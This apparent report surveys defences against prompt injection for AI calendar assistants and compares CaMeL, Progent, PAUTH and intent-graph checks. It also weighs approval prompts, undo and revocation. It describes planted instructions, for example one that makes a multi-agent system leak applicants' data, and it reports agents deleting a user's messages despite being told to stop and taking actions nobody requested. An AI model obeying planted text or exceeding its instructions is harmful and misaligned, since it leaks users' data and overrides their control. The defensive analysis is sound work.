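Security results mean little without the share of ordinary tasks that still work, because a system that refused every call would stop every attack. Two later projects, *Agent-Sentry* (March 2026) and *SecureClaw* (June 2026), tested CaMeL while evaluating their own defences. *SecureClaw* also covers Progent.

| System | Tested by | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks |
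|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *Agent-Sentry* | 0.7% | 31.0% completed |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 completed |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many completed as without it |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | At least 20 of 629 | 59 of 97 completed |
| Intent graph, all checks | Shavit | 3.3%, down from 45.7% | 40% had a flagged or blocked call |
| Intent graph, fewer checks | Shavit | 4.3% | 25% had a flagged or blocked call |

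These figures do not give a fair ranking, because the tests used different models and methods. *SecureClaw* reports only that Progent's attack count was 20 higher than its own, so Progent's count is at least 20. The developers of a rival system also have little reason to tune CaMeL or Progent carefully. Still, both projects found that CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed under a third of the tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) summarises the original results as near-zero attack success with high utility, so the later tests support the security claim much better than the utility claim.

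Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0 percent attack success rate by assuming a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

Shavit's figures come from replaying old recordings, so the agent could not try another route after a refusal. In the version with fewer checks, the auditor ignored the order of steps and let the client read the user's own data freely, on the grounds that an injected read does no damage until the agent writes or sends something. The 4.3 percent therefore counts attacks only at the first harmful step. In this version, 8.8 percent of the harmless tasks had a call blocked outright. The second model withdrew 7 of 28 false alarms and none of 226 correct ones, taking about 3.6 seconds each time.

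AgentDojo includes a much simpler defence that did nearly as well. Before the agent starts, a model picks the relevant tools but sets no conditions on their arguments. Shavit calculates that this filter reduced successful attacks to 6.5 percent without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. For a request to move a meeting, such a filter would remove the deletion tool, but the agent could still move the wrong meeting or choose the wrong time.

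The recordings came from a model released in May 2024. When Shavit tried a newer one, GPT-5.2, it followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, so the auditor had nothing to prevent. Attackers can write better instructions than AgentDojo's standard ones, as Miggo did for Gemini, but the large reductions in the table partly reflect how easy it was to mislead older models.

Two studies from October 2026 found limits in other settings. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control for an agent that types commands into a computer. Neither measurably improved security, and Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with usable data. A typed command can do many things at once and lacks the named arguments of a calendar call, so these results are weak evidence about calendars.

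Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a gap that matters more for assistants made up of several agents. They gave one agent access to a database of job applicants, another access to email and chat, and put a third in charge, with CaMeL protecting each one. The user asked for a summary to go to Julie on Slack. An instruction planted in the database passed through the database agent and the agent in charge as untrusted data. The agent in charge put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to Julie.

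On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with a version that keeps instructions and data separate when agents communicate. Standard attacks therefore rarely exploit the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. A scheduling agent that receives its orders from another agent would be exposed in the same way.

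### Three hard requests

An agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks from the start, and according to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of the 97 require it to change its plan along the way. In *Agent-Sentry*'s tests, CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents with more open-ended work, because its planner couldn't write a full program in advance. People also make open-ended requests to calendar assistants.

"Clear my afternoon" could mean deleting the meetings, declining them or moving them to another day. An intent graph would probably include a deletion tool and leave the event identifier open, so a planted instruction could make the client delete Friday's meetings too. CaMeL's planner could write a loop that covers only this afternoon's events, but it would have to choose between deleting and moving them before the calendar was read. PAUTH's restricted Python has no loops, and the calendar service has no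 count of the events the request covers when it writes the slice. The client would probably have to read the calendar first and give the user a new request to sign, such as "Delete the budget review at two and the team call at four."

A request such as "Follow the instructions in the invitation" is harder to handle because the user has asked the assistant to obey an outsider. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of designs that plan first, because the planner isn't allowed to read the data that contains the steps. An intent graph for this request would contain little more than the step of reading the invitation. PAUTH marks the unknown values with a placeholder that no real value can match, so any call that depends on them triggers a question to the user.

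Progent comes closest to carrying out such a request. Shi and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything in Alice's weekly to-do email. The agent reads the email and proposes expanding its permissions to cover summarising the inbox and posting to Slack. A planted instruction in another email, to forward the inbox to a stranger, would also require an expansion. The solver correctly identifies both as expansions but can't distinguish Alice's wishes from the stranger's, so the approver has to know that the user agreed to follow only Alice's email.

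A third request might have clear steps but an argument that the client can fill in only after reading the calendar, such as "Invite the organiser of my three o'clock meeting to lunch on Friday at noon." PAUTH handles this well because a slice can specify the guest as `meeting.organiser`, and the calendar supplies the address later. In the refund task, PAUTH limited the payment to whoever had sent the matching $10.

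In PAUTH's own examples, the slices for the refund and the rent payment use a function that takes the first matching record. If the calendar service's model did the same when the user had two meetings at three, the slice would silently select one of them. An envelope also proves only that a value came from the calendar, and an outsider may have put it there. If the user asks the client to invite the organiser and the organiser is a scammer, PAUTH will allow the invitation.

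Services also can't predict a message's exact wording when the user asks the assistant to add a summary of the last meeting to the lunch invitation. PAUTH would presumably use its placeholder and ask the user to approve the text. CaMeL can let the quarantined model write the summary and then check who may read it, though planted text could still make the summary false.

### A model still has to interpret the request

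All these systems use a model to turn the user's words into a rule or a program, so their advantage over trusting the assistant's model is open to question. If the model misunderstands "Friday," strictly enforcing the resulting rule will move the meeting to the wrong day.

Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity and excess authority are separate problems. The instruction "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" is clear, yet under OAuth the user would have to let the agent transfer any amount to anyone. This justifies limiting the agent's authority, but it doesn't show that the limit will match what the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues warn that an estimate of those needs can be too narrow or too broad.

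A better answer is that PAUTH's translating model, CaMeL's planner and the model that writes the intent graph all interpret the user's request before they see outside data. An outsider who misleads the assistant later can't change what they wrote. The exception is in PAUTH, where the client may copy a value from a file into the request before the user signs it, to avoid asking the user a question. An attacker may have written that file, so PAUTH highlights the copied value and relies on the user to check it.

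*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) adds that these designs narrow the judgements that remain. A model or a person might only have to decide whether a request to move a meeting also justifies removing a guest, rather than whether a long conversation full of strangers' text is safe. The narrower question is much easier to answer and to check afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that translation mistakes are mostly harmless. PAUTH stops any call that doesn't match the slice, so a faulty slice will usually cause an unnecessary question. A faulty slice would allow a harmful call only if it happened to contain the attacker's exact amount and recipient, which is very unlikely.

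This is convincing for attacks but less so for misunderstandings, because two models can make the same mistake. Suppose that on Wednesday the user says "Friday" and means the Friday of the following week. The assistant's model and the calendar service's model will probably both choose this week's Friday, October 9. If both do, the call matches the slice, and the meeting moves to the wrong day without the user being asked to confirm. PAUTH's tests couldn't detect this, because the researchers had removed the ambiguity from the tasks.

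Sharma and colleagues suggest reducing such mistakes by having the agent restate the request before it acts. A user who sees "Friday, October 9 at 15:00" might notice that the date is wrong.

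## User approval, undoing and revoking

If users have to approve a change before the client makes it, they can catch mistakes that scopes and task rules would let through, such as an event on the wrong Friday, because only the user knows which Friday they meant. This works only if the user reads the date, and recent studies suggest that people often approve requests without much checking.

### Consent and confirmation

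A user gives *consent* once, when connecting an application to an account, and *confirmation* for a single action, just before the client carries it out.

Users consent before they make any particular request, so their consent shows only that they accepted a kind of access. It may not show that they wanted each permission. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, users who connect Google apps to ChatGPT must approve all the permissions it requests. Someone who only wants to ask about their schedule therefore gives the same consent as someone who wants ChatGPT to change it.

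The application asks the user to confirm after the model has written the tool call, so the request can name the specific event and time. Confirmation shows only that the user pressed a button while certain words were on the screen. The user may not have read them, or they may have described the call incorrectly.

An "always allow" button applies one approval to all similar actions that follow. A user who presses it while rescheduling coffee with a colleague may also have approved moving next month's board meeting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such options reduce interruptions by silently widening what the user trusts.

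The client has to enforce confirmation itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### What a confirmation has to show

The `update_event` call for the three o'clock meeting contains only an identifier and a new start time. To write a useful approval prompt, the client has to look up the event's title, current time and guests in the calendar, and add any defaults that will apply, such as notification emails. It shouldn't rely on the model's summary, because a model that has confused two meetings will probably describe the one the user asked for, and the summary will look right even though the call is wrong.

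This is a poor prompt:

```
The assistant wants to use your calendar.

Reschedule your meeting to Friday, as you asked.

[Always allow]   [Allow]   [Deny]
```

The model wrote the middle line, which would read the same for either of two meetings and for any Friday. The prompt also leaves out the emails. A better one would be:

```
You asked: "Move my three o'clock meeting to Friday"

Event    Budget review (organiser: Priya Shah)
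Now      Wednesday, October 7, 15:00–16:00
New      Friday, October 9, 15:00–16:00
Clash    Team call, Friday, 15:00–15:30
Emails   6 guests, 2 of them outside your company

[Move and notify]   [Move without emails]   [Don't move]
```

The client should show the meeting title as plain text in its own field, because the organiser wrote it and a title like "Security check passed, press Move" could otherwise look like part of the approval prompt. After the user approves, the client must send exactly the call it displayed, and ask again if any argument changes.

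Sometimes even the exact call is misleading, because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. When the agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. Similarly, an approval prompt for a calendar event would need to show that the event's description contains text from private meetings and that the whole department can read it.

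Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
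| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information seems to have helped, though it more than doubled the time people took. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

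Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request probably look less carefully. The consequence statement also depends on software that tracks where data came from, and that software missed about one in nine violations in a separate test.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

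Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, so Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time. The catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

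An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a person review everything as well would have caught very few more.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was removing most prompts from its own product. The testers also knew they were in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone looking at their own calendar, and a line of code is harder to judge than a meeting time. Still, the setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

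Yan studied a situation closer to the calendar example. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 percent of these 7 actions. A second group, who saw only 10 prompts because a model had approved the other actions, allowed 46.1 percent.

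A third group first set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing most of the decisions. They then approved 66.8 percent of the extra actions they were asked about.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport about the flight, and an extra step that the user knowingly welcomes isn't an unintended action. It is more worrying that people in the third group approved 24 of the 56 actions they were asked about, because they had earlier said the assistant should never take actions of that kind. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made them more relaxed.

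Studies of programmers suggest that familiarity makes people less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65 percent became more likely to approve. The effort they put into comments suggested that the increase came more from habit than from well-founded trust.

Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files. It found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and that prompts showing a command without its effect contributed to 31. Some reports involved both.

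### Asking only about some actions

If each approval prompt makes the next less effective, a client could save its prompts for actions that are hard to reverse or visible to other people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners care both whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by an undo button.

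The calculation for clarifying questions, which weighs the chance of a mistake, p, against the cost of asking, also applies to confirmations. But a prompt that the user ignores prevents nothing, so the calculation should also include d, the chance that the user notices the mistake:

```
p × d × cost of a wrong action  >  cost of the prompt
```

The threshold of 1 in 120, for a ten-second prompt and a mistake that takes twenty minutes to sort out, applies only if the user catches every mistake. If users notice mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about 1 in 16, or to 1 in 6 at the testers' rate after 50 prompts. These rates come from coding, so they only illustrate how inattention reduces the value of a routine prompt.

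Fewer prompts may not make people attentive. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, and Yan's participants were no more careful with ten prompts than with eighteen. But Yan's sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

The type of question may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Part of the difference must come from people having opinions about plans, but a calendar prompt also needs to draw out the user's opinion. Users can answer "Allow?" out of habit, but they have to make a choice when asked "Which meeting, the budget review or the team call?"

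The client also has to recognise which actions are hard to reverse, and it can't tell from a tool's name alone. `update_event` is easy to reverse for a dentist's appointment with no guests, but moving a meeting with six guests sends six emails. A sensible rule would require the user's confirmation to move an event only if it has guests. The client would need to look up the event before applying the rule.

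### What current assistants ask

Google relies partly on letting users undo changes. In March 2026, according to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, users could select Undo in the notification that appears after a calendar change. Gemini couldn't invite people to an event or change an existing event's location or description, which ruled out some of the actions most visible to others. It could reschedule a meeting that already had guests, and Google warned that Undo would not recall emails sent to them. After the 2025 invitation attacks, Google also added confirmations for more kinds of sensitive action, though Miggo later got past its defences.

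Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions* describes a separate consent step for Gemini Enterprise, the company's assistant for businesses. Users must authorise the calendar before the assistant can schedule meetings in it.

By default, ChatGPT uses the setting "Allow low-risk actions," according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an invitation and creating, editing or deleting a record among the actions that may need more review, so moving a meeting could trigger an approval prompt. Users can choose "Always ask" instead, and some can allow all actions. Users must confirm each trade or similar financial transaction made through a plugin, whatever they have allowed before.

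According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can create, update and delete calendar events, and outside Auto mode it needs approval for each action by default. In Auto mode, the action goes ahead unless an automated check flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. On October 22, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans. People on those plans who want to approve each calendar change will have to choose Manual mode, or set the tool to "Always ask" where that option exists.

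Anthropic admits that the check can miss risky actions. It also does little to guard against misunderstandings, because moving a meeting to the wrong Friday looks no riskier than moving it to the right one.

Claude can also operate a calendar in the browser through Anthropic's extension. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, one of which skips both the prompts and the automated check. Users who have set the connector's permissions carefully should therefore check the extension's settings too.

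Microsoft's rules for user approval in Copilot vary by calendar task. Vargas (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, explains that when a user asks Copilot to arrange a meeting, Copilot shows how each possible time fits the calendar and the user confirms one. When replying to invitations, Copilot follows standing instructions the user has written, such as always accepting the manager's meetings when free. Users can also let Copilot reschedule a particular event if a conflict arises. According to Microsoft, they choose the acceptable dates and times beforehand and can check the changes afterwards in Outlook's notifications.

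Under this last arrangement, the user makes a decision while already thinking about the event, and there are limits on what Copilot may do with it. The arrangement suits a weekly catch-up better than a job interview, because the user may not see the notification until after the new time has passed.

### What the user can reverse

The actions in the clinic and meeting example range from trivial to impossible to reverse:

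| Action | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Move the map view | Drag the map back | Nothing, unless the user has acted on it |
| Move an event with no guests | Move it back | Nothing, if the user notices in time |
| Delete an event | Restore it | Any cancellation emails |
| Move a meeting with guests | Move it back | Emails, and any plans the guests have changed |
| Send an invitation | Cancel the event | Guests may have read the title and description |
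| Disclose a location | Impossible | The recipient can keep it |

Scopes separate reading from writing, but that division doesn't match how easily a user can undo an action. A map search for a clinic near the user's home changes nothing at the map service, but it discloses the user's address, which the user can't take back. Deleting a private event requires write access, yet the user can restore it.

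With a *draft*, the assistant prepares an email or event, but other people don't see it until the user sends it. Gemini could not invite people, which had a similar effect because users had to add guests to a new event themselves. A draft protects users only if they read it, and it may already contain private text that the model copied from somewhere else.

With *delayed sending*, the client holds the call for perhaps thirty seconds so that the user can cancel it. The client must wait before contacting the calendar service, because the service may email guests as soon as it receives the change. The delay doesn't help if the user is away from the screen.

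Google Calendar keeps deleted events in a bin for about 30 days, and the user can restore them from there. Restoring an event doesn't recall any cancellation email already sent, and a guest may have accepted another invitation for that time. The user also has to know that the event is missing to restore it, so the client should keep a list of everything it has changed, with the old values.

### Ending an application's access

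Changing an assistant's approval settings doesn't remove its access. OpenAI says app permissions only determine when ChatGPT asks before using the access it already has. If a user sets the calendar to "Always ask", the access token still allows the same actions as before.

To remove the access, the user can disconnect the calendar in the assistant's settings or revoke the connection at the provider. Anthropic's instructions for Google users who have trouble reconnecting include deleting Claude's connections in their Google account. Revoking access at Google is the better choice if the user no longer trusts the client, because it doesn't depend on the client.

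Some connections need a different procedure. OpenAI's iCloud Calendar plugin uses an app-specific password, which the user creates in their Apple account for one application. The user can revoke the plugin's access by deleting that password.

Revocation may not take effect immediately. Some services check an access token's signature and expiry date without querying the authorization server to see whether the user has revoked it. Such a token keeps working until it expires, so a one-hour lifetime limits the delay to an hour. A short lifetime does not undo changes the client has already made.

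Revoking access also doesn't delete data that the model has already retrieved. Anthropic stores what Claude retrieves from a calendar with the chat where the user requested it, and the user can delete it by deleting that chat. OpenAI says ChatGPT may remember relevant information from an app if the user has turned on Memory, which has its own settings. After an incident, the user should check saved chats and memories, as well as the calendar's sharing list, because an outsider may still have access.

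### Keeping uninvited events off the calendar

Users can also limit how much text from strangers the assistant reads. If they set "Add invitations to my calendar" in Google Calendar to add invitations only after they respond by email, unanswered invitations stay off the schedule, and the assistant doesn't receive their titles and descriptions when it lists the week's events. The option for known senders is more convenient but lets in any invitation from a contact whose account an attacker has taken over.

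Under the stricter setting, a user who forgets to answer a genuine invitation may miss the meeting. The invitation also stays in the inbox, where an assistant connected to email can still read it. Claude can respond to invitations too, so an attacker could plant an instruction to accept one, which would put the event on the calendar after all. Users who rely on this setting should keep approval switched on for replies to invitations, or answer them without the assistant.
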